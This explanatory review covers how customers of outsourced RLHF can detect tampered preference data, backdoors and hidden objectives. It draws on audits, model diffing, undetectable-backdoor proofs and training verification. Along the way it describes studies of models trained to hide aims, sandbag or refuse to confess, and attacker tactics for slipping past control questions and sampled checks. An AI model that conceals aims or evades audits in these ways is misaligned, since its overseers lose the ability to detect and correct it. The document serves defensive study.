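Preference data can be biased even if nobody intends any harm. If raters paste the answers into a chatbot and copy its verdict, the chatbot's developer becomes a feedback provider without the customer's knowledge. Any bias in the chatbot then affects all of those labels in the same direction.

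Estimates of how often paid workers use AI vary widely. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, used AI to summarise research abstracts. Summarising is easy to hand to a chatbot, so the rate may be lower for other work.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI use by fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on Mechanical Turk. They relied on clues such as pasted text and couldn't confirm their suspicions, but the gap is so large that where a provider recruits its raters may matter a great deal. A customer who receives only a file of labels can't collect these clues, though whoever runs the labelling website can.

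*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. The study matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of their 712,930 submissions. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT for at least one study, but only 1% of the submissions involved it. The 5% of users who did this most often accounted for 64% of those submissions.

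These figures are more reassuring about how common AI use is than about the safeguards against it. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, almost the same rate as for the rest. They also approved all 60 for which the instructions had clearly banned AI and a payment decision was on record. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers. Prolific's AI detector doesn't cover fixed answers, which include preference labels.

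Sehgal and colleagues studied research tasks, not preference labelling. They looked only at people who used ChatGPT at least weekly, which could make the estimate too high, and didn't see their use of other chatbots, which could make it too low. Prolific also has a better reputation for quality than many of its competitors.

Evidence about the companies that sell training data is thinner. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work. One advertisement showed a dashboard from Outlier, which Scale AI owns. Some of these offers may be scams, but if buyers get working accounts, the person judging the answers isn't the person the company vetted.

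*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier and complained that other people there tried to cheat the system. This is one anonymous post, but it fits with the undelivered and poor-quality data that Lambert describes. None of this suggests that a supplier was trying to steer a customer's model.

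### Detecting AI judgements from the labels

A preference label contains no writing to examine for signs of AI use, and researchers find AI use hard to prove even when workers write full answers. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed researchers who collect such answers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use, nine had learned of it because workers told them, and only five had used automated detection tools.

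A customer can still look for patterns across many labels. In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a program to tell human judgements from AI ones using only the judgements and the answers being judged. It uses known tendencies of AI judges, such as favouring longer or more complex answers. Its F1 score on human preferences from HelpSteer3, a public dataset, was 64% for single judgements and 85% for groups of 16 judgements from the same source.

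A real customer would probably do worse, because most preference files show only which answer was chosen and which was rejected, not how strongly the judge preferred one. When Li and colleagues removed that information, the detection score fell from 73% to 58%. AI judgements were also harder to detect when they came from a mixture of models, or from models whose answers people rate highly.

Another method, from *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025), compares raters with each other. The customer has an AI model label the same pairs, then checks whether two raters agree in ways that the AI labels can't explain.

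For example, suppose honest raters chose the first answer on 70% of the pairs where the AI model chose it. Two honest raters might agree on 73% of these pairs. If the customer compares one rater's verdict on one of these pairs with the other's verdict on a different one, the verdicts will match by chance 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). The 15-point difference suggests that both raters read the answers. A rater who copied the AI model would match an honest rater 70% of the time in both comparisons, so the difference would be zero.

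Zhang and colleagues found that this works against lazy raters, who copy an AI model or click at random on some of the pairs. They warn that catching raters who work out an honest answer and then report a different one may require extensive checks against known answers. A provider that flips labels on one topic does the same thing, and preferences often have no known answers to check against.

A customer who knew exactly who or what produced each preference label still couldn't tell from that whether the label was honest, because a qualified person can give a false judgement and an AI judge can follow the customer's instructions faithfully.

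### How often honest raters disagree

Honest people often disagree about which answer is better, so a customer cannot reliably detect a false label by asking a second person.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) measured how well raters agreed in two collections of human judgements, using weighted kappa. This statistic is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly, and it counts larger disagreements more heavily. Agreement in both collections was closer to chance than to perfect. Kappa was 0.389 in HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which three to five people judged each pair, and 0.268 in the other collection, which had four judgements per pair.

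In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained experts and members of the public judged the same 209 pairs and could call a pair a tie. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%, or about nine pairs. In the remaining quarter, one group saw a tie and the other didn't.

This suggests a customer should let raters record ties. Raters who have to choose may pick almost at random when two answers seem equally good, and flipped labels are hard to tell apart from those choices. A flipped label is easier to notice if honest raters rarely give opposite verdicts. But this was a small test on one company's data, so the 4.5% may not apply elsewhere.

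The same person may also score very similar items differently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that one person gave to such items on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a public collection of ratings of chatbot answers, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One rater gave three routine chatbot replies to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

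In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, the figure was 36%. This overstates the problem, because some of the paired requests really differed in harmfulness. Among requests with the same meaning but different wording, scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues found such inconsistencies even among raters who passed attention checks.

If a customer found the original rater and asked them to judge a pair again, a different answer wouldn't prove that the provider had changed the first one. The customer can only recheck many pairs and look for more disagreement than it would expect from honest raters.

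### Relabelling a random sample

Suppose, for illustration, that two honest raters agree on 73% of pairs and a feedback provider has flipped 5% of the labels at random. The customer hires trustworthy raters to relabel a random sample of the pairs without seeing the original labels.

The new raters agree with 73% of the honest labels. They agree with only 27% of the flipped ones, because a flipped label matches the new judgement only when the two honest raters would have disagreed. The overall agreement is therefore:

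0.95 × 73% + 0.05 × 27% = 70.7%

The customer has to detect a fall of 2.3 percentage points. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, chance typically moves the result by about 1.4 points, so a fall of that size could easily be due to chance. The customer needs about 3,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the flips if there are any (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there are none (5% significance).

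Even this assumes the customer knows the honest rate is 73%. If the customer has to estimate that rate from a separate set of trusted pairs, it needs about 6,000 pairs in each set.

Low agreement also doesn't show that anyone flipped labels. Agreement would be the same 70.7% if raters had clicked at random on 10% of the pairs and judged the rest honestly. The customer can't pick out the flipped labels either, because only about one in eight of the pairs on which the old and new labels differ would be flipped. The rest would be ordinary differences of opinion.

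Now suppose the provider flipped every pair on one topic and none elsewhere. If that topic makes up 5% of the data, overall agreement is still 70.7%, but agreement within the topic falls from 73% to 27%. A customer that relabels 30 pairs on the topic should find about 8 matches instead of 22, a difference more than large enough to reveal the flips.

The customer doesn't know which topic to examine, so it could list 100 possible topics and relabel 30 pairs on each, or 3,000 in total. If it investigates any topic where 13 or fewer of the new labels match the originals, it has about a 98% chance of catching the attack and only about a 6% chance of a false alarm anywhere on the list.

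But this works only if the attacker's topic is on the list and the customer defines it narrowly enough. If the provider flips every pair about one brand of car, and that brand appears in a tenth of the car pairs, agreement on cars as a whole falls only to about 68%. In a sample of 30 car pairs, the customer would expect 20 or 21 matches instead of 22.

The provider can also flip fewer pairs. If it flipped a quarter of the pairs on the topic, as in the mildest version of Entezami and Naseh's attack, agreement within the topic would be about 62%. The customer would then need about 125 pairs to detect the change, even if it had guessed the topic correctly.

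A customer without a list can sort the disagreements from a random sample by subject. In this example, if the provider flipped every pair on the topic, the topic would make up 5% of the sample but about 12% of the disagreements. However, honest people disagree more about some subjects than others, so a cluster of disagreements about a political question may arise without any tampering. The customer would have to compare the disagreement rate with the rate among trusted raters on the same subject.

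### Control questions

A cheaper check is for the customer to mix control questions, whose right answers it already knows, into the pairs it sends for labelling. Liu and colleagues argue that a good control question must have a clear answer and look like the ordinary items. The customer learns little from a wrong label when the two answers are about equally good, and raters can take care with a question that looks unusual and rush through the rest.

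An experiment with 90 raters on Prolific compared two kinds of control question. One kind contained an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option. The other consisted of ordinary preference pairs on which a reward model was very confident. For each kind, the experiment compared accuracy on the remaining pairs between raters who answered every control question correctly and raters who made a mistake. The gap was larger with the ordinary-looking questions, so these were better at identifying careful raters.

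Explicit instructions are also a poor test of origin, since Xu and Malkin note that AI models can pass typical attention checks.

Liu and colleagues wanted to catch individual raters who put in too little effort. A dishonest provider is harder to catch because it handles every item from every batch and could notice which pairs the customer sends repeatedly. It could also run a public reward model over the pairs, assume the ones with the most obvious answers are control questions, and label those honestly. The attacker would lose little by doing this, because flipped labels on obvious pairs are the easiest to notice.

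The provider may not need to recognise the control questions. Suppose the customer includes 50, spread across the same subjects as the rest of the data, and the provider flips every label on a topic that makes up 5% of the data. On average, only two or three control questions would concern that topic. Two or three extra mistakes wouldn't look unusual, because honest raters might get up to five of the 50 wrong anyway. That estimate is based on the confident reward model, which matched human labels a little over 90% of the time on most of the datasets that Liu and colleagues tested.

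Control questions are least useful on subjects where opinion is divided. If a customer asks which of two reasonable political replies is better, there is no clear answer to check the provider's choice against. Yet a provider might well want to influence the model on such subjects.

Test questions work better when the customer manages its own raters, because it can then decide who sees which question, keep the questions secret and track each rater's results over time. A customer that uses a provider usually has to trust the provider to pass the questions to human raters in the normal way.

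### When every label is genuine

None of these checks reveals a provider that steers the model by choosing which genuine judgements to deliver. The file matches its hash, and real people made the judgements and reported their actual preferences. When the customer relabels a sample, it finds the usual level of agreement on each pair.

The selection may even look like good practice. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent raters had given harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so removing the others made the data stricter. A provider that wanted a stricter model could remove these raters and truthfully call this quality control, while one that wanted a more permissive model could leave them in without needing to explain why.

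These were ratings of requests, not choices between answers, and Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model on the filtered data, so the effect on a finished model is unknown. To find out whether a provider had selected judgements for its own ends, the customer would need to see those it collected but left out, which normally only the provider has.

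## What tests of the finished model can show

A customer that can't inspect the training has to judge the provider by the finished model. Depending on the service, the customer may have only API access, API access plus the reward model, or the full weights. If the base model is public, the customer can also compare it with the finished model.

### An ordinary test set

The usual check is to run the model on examples kept out of the training data. A customer with only an API can send the same prompts to the tuned and untuned models and ask people which answers they prefer. But tampering that affects only answers on a subject that makes up 1% of the test would barely change the overall result.

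A customer who also has the reward model can measure its accuracy, but this may reveal little more. In the mildest attack that Entezami and Naseh tested, DistilBERT's accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points. With 2,000 test pairs, chance alone typically shifts such a score by about 1.1 points (its standard error). The customer would need about 4,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the fall, and would also need to know what an honestly trained model would have scored.

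Entezami and Naseh knew this because they had trained an honest model themselves. A real customer sees one score and has nothing to compare it to. The GPT-2 reward model from the same mild attack scored 65.6%, close to the honest DistilBERT model's 65.7%, so neither score would look suspicious on its own.

### Tests by topic

The customer can learn more by testing each topic separately, starting with those the provider has an interest in, such as its own products, its owners and its competitors. Suppose people normally prefer the tuned model's answers 70% of the time, but only 30% on a topic the provider has tampered with. In a test of 50 prompts on that topic, they would prefer its answers about 15 times instead of 35, a difference far too large to be chance.

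This works for an attack that reverses a preference, if the customer tests the right topic. A weaker attack is harder to detect, because it may shrink the reward gap between two answers without changing which one scores higher.

A customer with the reward model should therefore look at the size of the gaps as well. But an honest reward model will also have smaller gaps on topics that people disagree about more. To distinguish tampering from ordinary disagreement, the customer needs to know what gap its own data should have produced.

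### A reference reward model

The customer can find this out by training its own small reward model on the original preference pairs. It doesn't have to be good enough to use for training a language model. One as small as DistilBERT would do, and the customer could train it on a single graphics card.

If the operator supplies its reward model, the customer can score the same pairs with that model and a reference model, then compare the score gaps on each topic. The two models will generally differ, since a larger model usually fits the data more closely. But if the operator's gaps are slightly larger than the reference model's on 40 topics and less than half as large on one, the customer should look closely at the topic that breaks the pattern.

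The customer can also run the operator's reward model on the labeled pairs it originally sent for training. A model trained on the original labels should reproduce most of them. A cluster of mismatches in pairs about one company would suggest that the operator had flipped the labels on those pairs.

The customer has no guarantee that the reward model it receives is the one used to train the language model. A dishonest operator could train the language model against a corrupted reward model, then hand over a clean one. The customer should therefore also check the language model's answers with the reference model, which it can do even if it can only reach the language model through an API.

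The customer sends the same prompts on each topic to the tuned and untuned models and scores both sets of answers with a reference model. Honest training should raise the average score on most topics. If the difference between the two models' scores on a prompt has a standard deviation of 1, then the average difference over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.1, so a fall of 0.3 on one topic would stand out.

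Entezami and Naseh used their clean reward model in much the same way and detected even the mildest attack. But they did so by comparing the attacked language models with honestly trained ones, which a customer wouldn't have.

Comparing the finished model with a reference model trained on the original pairs can reveal that an operator altered them, but not that a feedback provider flipped the labels before delivery, because the reference model would learn the same false preferences. The comparison would also usually fail to detect a backdoor.

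### Audits for hidden aims

In the tests described so far, the customer has a list of topics to check. In an alignment audit, the auditors look for an unwanted aim without knowing what it is. Researchers test these audits by training a hidden aim into a model and asking other people to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit its reward in unintended ways and to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that examined the model found the hidden objective. By contrast, it says that access to prompts and answers alone wasn't enough in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), where auditors had to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The rules of that game also banned the auditors from identifying the original models, since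 they could then have compared them with the models under test.

Two games with human teams are too few to show which kinds of access matter most. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours and replaced the human auditors with an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. One behaviour was subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

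All 56 models came from Llama 3.3 70B. For each behaviour, half of the models learned from conversations that demonstrated it and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, either by showing them examples of the desired responses or by using KTO, a method similar to DPO, which also penalised confessions.

The auditor chatted with a model, used one extra tool and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated each audit 16 times.

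| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
| None | Prompts and answers | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second AI model writing many inputs | Control over the exact text the model receives | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | Control over the exact text the model receives | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer that the auditor has begun, with the same help | Control over the start of the answer | 51.6% |
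| The three methods above, without the second AI model | As above | 34.5–35.0% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | Weights | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't read the model's weights, but an ordinary chat API may not support these tools. Customers who have downloaded a model can give it any text they like, so having the weights can help even if they never examine them.

Asking a model to write the user's message worked especially well on the model that flattered Anthropic researchers. That model often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the auditor a clue. With this method, the auditor found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 audits of the more weakly protected models. A customer who knows its training prompts could look for invented users who don't resemble anyone in them. But an operator that only flips labels adds no new prompts, so the customer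 may find nothing this way.

Tools that examined a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% for models trained on documents and then on examples of not confessing. They made little difference for models trained on conversations, and made results slightly worse for models trained with KTO. For models trained on conversations and then with KTO, the average success rate was 22%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

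These hardest models are probably the closest to what a dishonest provider would produce, since preference training also uses conversations and rewards some answers over others. A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect further work on the tools to help.

Success was also easier than it would be in practice, because every model had something to find and one right guess in ten counted as success. Even a customer with an honest model would get ten guesses and have to investigate them all. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), models with no implanted loyalty sometimes gave answers that looked loyal when the prompts were extreme, so a few such answers are weak evidence.

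### Comparing internal activity with a clean model

A customer with the full weights can look for prompts that the model handles unusually, without reading its answers. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) do this in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, using a public model they assume is clean. The public model doesn't have to be the exact version the suspect model was trained from.

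The method has three steps:

1. Run the suspect model on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record its internal activity.
2. Train the clean model to reproduce that activity.
3. Give both models a wider range of prompts and find those on which their activity differs most.

The clean model learns to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models respond differently when the trigger appears.

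They also diverge on related prompts, which makes the method useful to someone who doesn't know the trigger. One test model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter produced an unusually large difference, and so did prompts about being obsessed with other fictional worlds. A customer could work out the trigger from these two clues.

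Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight models with backdoors, and prompts containing the trigger stood out in all of them. Two of the backdoors came from poisoned preference data, which makes them especially relevant here. Their triggers were arbitrary strings of characters, so no related prompts could lead an auditor to them. Harmful requests stood out even without the trigger, but Haselhorst and colleagues had no formal way to separate the effects of tampering from ordinary differences in how two models refuse such requests.

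The method also assumes that ordinary prompts don't trigger the hidden behaviour. If an operator has biased a model against a popular brand, the 10,000 prompts may include questions about that brand. The clean model would then learn the bias too, and the two models would no longer differ on it.

All the models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The researchers tried to hide only one of the backdoors from the test, and their attempts made that backdoor much less reliable, which is encouraging. They warn that a model may be unsafe even if the test finds no difference, and that any difference it does find may be unintentional.

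### Comparing the model with its starting version

The strongest position is to have the weights of both the finished model and the exact model it started from. After a DPO job, the customer can then calculate the reward that the training implied for any answer. For two answers A and B to the same prompt:

implied gap = β × (change in ln P(A) − change in ln P(B))

P(A) is the probability the model assigns to answer A, and the change is from the starting model to the finished one. If β is 0.1, and training raised ln P by 5 for the detailed weather answer and lowered it by 17 for the vague one, the implied gap is 0.1 × (5 + 17) = 2.2.

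The customer can run this calculation on every pair it sent to the operator. If the operator trained honestly, most pairs should have a positive gap, in favour of the chosen answer. If the operator flipped the pairs about one company, many of those pairs would have negative gaps. The operator can't hide this by handing over a clean reward model, because the customer calculates the gaps from the finished model. These predictions follow from the DPO formula, but it would take an experiment to show how clearly a partial attack stands out. An operator that trained honestly on the file and then added a backdoor would still pass this test.

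The customer can look for changes beyond its own pairs with model diffing, a group of methods that search for differences between two versions of a model. *Diff Mining* (2026) introduces one of the simplest, which runs both models on ordinary text and lists the words whose scores the training raised most often. If a customer trained a model to write database queries and the list is mostly words about whales, the training has changed something it shouldn't have. The method needs the models' scores for possible next words but not their weights, so it could work through an API that reports those scores. It found hidden aims even when the data that taught them was mixed with ordinary-looking examples.

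*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several of these methods on the same backdoored models, all based on Qwen3.5 4B. The hidden behaviours included bringing up whales, obeying harmful requests and taking a negative view of Elon Musk. None of the methods needed the training data or the trigger.

The best method compared the models' weights and translated the main differences into lists of words. In 11 of 12 tests, a word that named the hidden behaviour appeared among the first ten. Half of these tests used backdoors trained to leave no trace on ordinary prompts. This training badly weakened methods that compare the models' answers or internal activity on ordinary text, but had little effect on the weight comparison. Other changes hid a backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the other methods. No single method worked against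 both kinds of concealment, so a customer should use at least two methods of different kinds.

The result of 11 out of 12 is also better than a customer could expect, because Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which word to look for. The method produces several lists of words for each layer of the model, and a customer would have to notice the important word among many irrelevant ones.

It can also be hard to tell a backdoor from the effects of the training that the customer asked for. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying models' internal workings, also says it can be hard to tell which features of a fine-tuned model come from the fine-tuning.

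In these experiments, the backdoor was the main thing that training changed. A real RLHF job may change a model's tone, response length, refusals and much else, so the customer has to look for changes that its own preference pairs can't explain. A customer that asked for a friendlier model should expect friendly words on the list, but the name of the operator's cloud storage product would need an explanation.

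### A mathematical limit on detection

All of these methods failed on some model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases even a better test couldn't catch every backdoor. The attacker in the paper is a dishonest training service. In one example, a bank pays the service for a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The service keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly so that the classifier approves it.

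They prove two main results:

- **Testing with inputs only.** A dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without the key can find, in a realistic amount of computing time, even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. This assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Most modern cryptography relies on the same assumption.
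- **Testing with full access.** For two simple kinds of neural network, each with a single hidden layer, a trainer can add a backdoor that nobody can detect in a realistic amount of time, even with all the weights and the training data. This assumes that certain other mathematical problems are too hard to solve. One group of these problems also underlies encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

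The guarantee that a backdoor is undetectable even with full access to the model is much stronger, but it covers far fewer models. In the version that works for any classifier, Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the backdoor from someone reading the weights, so a customer might see that something was there without being able to trigger it.

Both results are about models that choose between two labels, not language models, which write long answers. The first probably still applies loosely to a customer who has only API access to a language model. Nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts, and the customer can't see what the operator has added behind the API. A customer who downloads a well-known open model is in a better position, because they know which components it should have and could notice extra ones.

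The second result is harder to extend to RLHF. The trainer in that proof uses the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training, so a check of the training process has to cover those numbers too. The networks in the proof get their hidden layer directly from random numbers, whereas an RLHF job usually starts from a model whose weights are already fixed, and often public. That leaves fewer random choices, such as the order of the data and the starting values of an adapter. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such backdoors are possible with other popular training methods, and whether those in their second result could survive further training.

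The theorem also applies to only some attacks. An undetectable backdoor must almost never activate on ordinary inputs, or the customer could find it by ordinary testing. An operator that wants a model to recommend its products to everyone who asks about cloud storage can't meet this condition. Goldwasser and colleagues add that backdoors planted by poisoning data are probably detectable, because known methods look for the statistical traces they leave. Their results are therefore of little help to a feedback provider, which can change only the data. They matter most for a platform operator that wants a rare trigger and can send prompts to the finished model.

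### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to stop it from working. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest averaging a classifier's results over many slightly altered copies of each input. If a bank does this, a tiny change to a loan application has almost no effect on the decision, whether or not the classifier contains a backdoor.

The customer has to know roughly how large a change the attacker needs, because altering the copies too little leaves the backdoor working, and altering them too much causes the classifier to make more mistakes on honest applications. An attacker who knows the size of the alterations can design a backdoor that survives them.

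It's harder to do this with text, because changing one word in a prompt can change the right answer. A rough equivalent is to have another model rephrase each prompt. This might remove a trigger that depends on an exact string of characters, but it wouldn't remove one that depends on the subject of the conversation. Some rephrased triggers might still work, as similar triggers did in Fu and colleagues' tests.

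The customer can also train the downloaded model further to try to erase the hidden behaviour, but the evidence on backdoors is discouraging. Haselhorst and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. Training on such prompts can even make a model's trigger harder to find. In Ersoy and colleagues' experiment, the backdoor that the attacker added gradually often still worked after further safety training.

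Further training on ordinary data has little effect on a backdoor because the data doesn't contain the trigger, so the model never makes the mistake that the training would correct. In their survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of training rarely worked against attacks from another. A customer who trains a model further also has to test its safety again, since even harmless examples can make the model less safe.

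Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer could, in theory, rewrite any neural network so that it gives exactly the same outputs but gradient descent, the standard training method, never changes it. A customer would soon notice when further training had no effect. A trainer who protected only the backdoor and let the rest of the model learn normally would be harder to catch, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

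Flipped labels on a whole topic should be easier to undo than a backdoor. The customer's original pairs include that topic, so further training on them directly counters the false preference, even if the customer doesn't know which topic the operator chose. But a customer who can run that training has the data, computers and skill to do all of the RLHF without the provider, and starting again from the public base model would be safer.

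## Proving that the training was done as agreed

Besides testing the finished model, a customer can ask the operator to prove that the training run used the agreed data, starting model and settings. A complete proof would rule out flipped labels and backdoors added during training, including those that no test could find.

The obvious way to check the training is to repeat the whole run and compare the results, but this costs as much as the original training. A customer can't do it if the operator keeps the base model's weights secret. Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper methods, some of which keep the weights hidden.

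### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor. It prevents other software on the machine, including the operating system, from changing the program or data inside it. In a process called remote attestation, the processor measures the program and signs the result. A customer can check the signature from anywhere to learn which program produced an answer.

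The simplest plan would be to do all the training inside a TEE. Jin and colleagues tried this with a small image model, and training took 211 seconds instead of 7. Their large language models didn't fit in the TEE, which had only 16 GB of memory. Some graphics processors now have TEEs, but support varies, and a large training run uses many processors.

A TEE also requires the customer to trust the company that made the chip. Jin and colleagues do not address attacks on TEEs, and they acknowledge that a compromised TEE would undermine their guarantees. The operator usually has physical control of the machine, so it has more opportunity to attack the TEE than an outsider.

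### How AFTUNE checks a run

Jin and colleagues' AFTUNE system lets the operator train on ordinary hardware. It uses a TEE only afterwards, to recalculate small parts of the run.

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers (Llama 3.1 8B has 32). In each training step, the training software runs a batch of examples through the layers, measures the model's error and sends corrections back from the last layer to the first. AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers for a few consecutive steps, such as layers 5 to 8 during steps 17 to 24. A block's results depend only on its starting weights, the values arriving from the layers below and the corrections arriving from the layers above, so the TEE can recalculate the block without loading the rest of the model.

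An audit works as follows:

1. The operator publishes a hash of the base model before it agrees any job, and the customer hashes its own prompts, answers and labels.
2. During training, the operator saves the values that cross the edges of each block and sends their hashes to the customer.
3. After training, the customer chooses which blocks to check.
4. The TEE loads the saved values for those blocks, checks them against the hashes and repeats the calculation.
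5. The TEE tells the customer whether the results match, without revealing any weights.

The hashes can be relied on even though the suspected operator computed them, because each block's inputs are its neighbours' outputs. If the operator invents the values entering one block, the neighbouring block that should have produced them will fail a check. The chain ends at the base model's published hash and the customer's own data, which the operator can't change.

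The customer must keep its choice of blocks secret until it has all the hashes. If the operator knew that the customer would check only steps 17 to 24, it could train honestly during those steps and flip labels during the others. Once the operator has sent the hashes, it can't replace the record of a dishonest step with that of an honest one. Jin and colleagues recommend checking blocks only after training has finished, because even the timing of earlier checks could help the operator guess which blocks the customer tends to choose.

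The TEE has to allow for small rounding differences between processors, which an attacker might try to exploit. Jin and colleagues found that altering a model's behaviour required weight changes orders of magnitude larger than these differences.

The published hash of the base model prevents the operator from preparing a special version for one customer, but a backdoor already present in every customer's copy would still pass the audit.

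### What the checks cost

Jin and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 2,048 examples. With blocks of 4 layers and 8 steps, recording the run increased training time by 21%, from 63 to 76 seconds, and took up 146 GB of storage. At that rate, one pass over 100,000 examples would need about 7 terabytes. These figures are for a simple training algorithm. With AdamW, which is more commonly used for language models, recording increased training time by 33% and took up 207 GB.

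Checking one block took about 48 seconds in the TEE. Checking all of the roughly 130 blocks in the run would take about an hour and three-quarters, compared with just over a minute of training. Several TEEs could share the work, but most customers would probably check only a sample of the blocks.

A customer who uses the model through an API also needs to know that the operator is serving the model it trained. AFTUNE can check individual answers in a similar way. For Llama 3.1 8B, this added 4% to the response time with blocks of four layers, and checking one answer took 12.5 seconds. Jin and colleagues warn that an operator could hide tampering with answers in the rounding error of bfloat16, a common low-precision number format, so the operator would have to serve the model at higher precision.

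### How likely a sample is to catch tampering

Suppose the operator has tampered with k blocks and the customer checks each block with probability π. The chance that the customer checks at least one of the tampered blocks is approximately:

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − π)^k

In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the operator poisons about 205 of the 2,048 training examples (10%). Each group of 8 steps uses 128 examples, so an operator that keeps the poisoned examples together can fit them into two groups. Poisoned text enters the model at the lowest layers, so the operator needs to tamper with only two blocks. If the customer checks 20% of all blocks, it has a 35.9% chance of catching the tampering.

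The customer does much better by checking only input blocks, which contain the lowest layers. Jin and colleagues report a 97.8% detection rate for an input-only strategy with a 10% sampling rate. The sampling rate has to mean 10% of all the blocks in the run, which is enough to cover about 85% of the input blocks. Checking only 10% of the input blocks would give the customer about a 19% chance of detection.

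The same formula applies to the dishonest platform that Entezami and Naseh tested. In their mildest attack, the platform flipped 387 of 6,192 pairs. With batches of 8 pairs and blocks of 4 steps, each group of steps uses 32 pairs, so the flipped pairs occupy at least 13 groups. If the customer checks one relevant block in each group with 10% probability, it detects the tampering in a single pass about 75% of the time (1 − 0.9¹³). In the full attack, the 1,548 flipped pairs occupy at least 49 groups, and the chance of detection rises to about 99%.

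However, a customer worried about flipped labels should probably check the blocks at the top of the stack, where the labels enter, rather than the input block. An operator can feed both answers into the model unchanged and swap the labels only when calculating the error, after the last layer. The lower layers then process the right text and receive corrections that match the record. Checking the input block too would also catch altered text, but would double the work.

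The figure of 13 groups assumes the operator can choose the order of the data and put all the flipped pairs together. If the two sides agree on a random order beforehand, and the platform flips random pairs on its topic as Entezami and Naseh's did, about 87% of the groups will contain at least one flipped pair. Checking two groups would reveal the tampering about 98% of the time. An operator that chose its 387 pairs from the groups with the most pairs on the topic would still have to alter roughly 35 groups, and the customer's 10% checks would catch it about 97% of the time.

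But an operator that knows about the checks could edit the weights directly during a single step instead of flipping labels, and this might affect only one block. In Jin and colleagues' example, an operator changes 10% of the model's parameters this way, and a customer who checks half the blocks has a 50% chance of noticing. AFTUNE is therefore much better at detecting an attack spread over many steps than at detecting a small edit that plants a backdoor. To rule out such an edit, the customer has to check every block.

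### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For a training step, the provider might prove that applying the agreed calculation to weights and data with known fingerprints produces new weights whose fingerprint is also known. A false statement has only a negligible chance of passing. The customer learns neither the weights nor the intermediate values, and doesn't have to trust a chip or rely on sampling.

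The difficulty is that making the proof takes a lot of computation. *zkDL* (2023) describes a system that took less than a second per training step for a network with 10 million parameters, which is less than a hundredth the size of the smallest modern language models that companies usually fine-tune. A 2024 system took 15 minutes per step for a network of about the same size, although it also combined the proofs from many steps into one.

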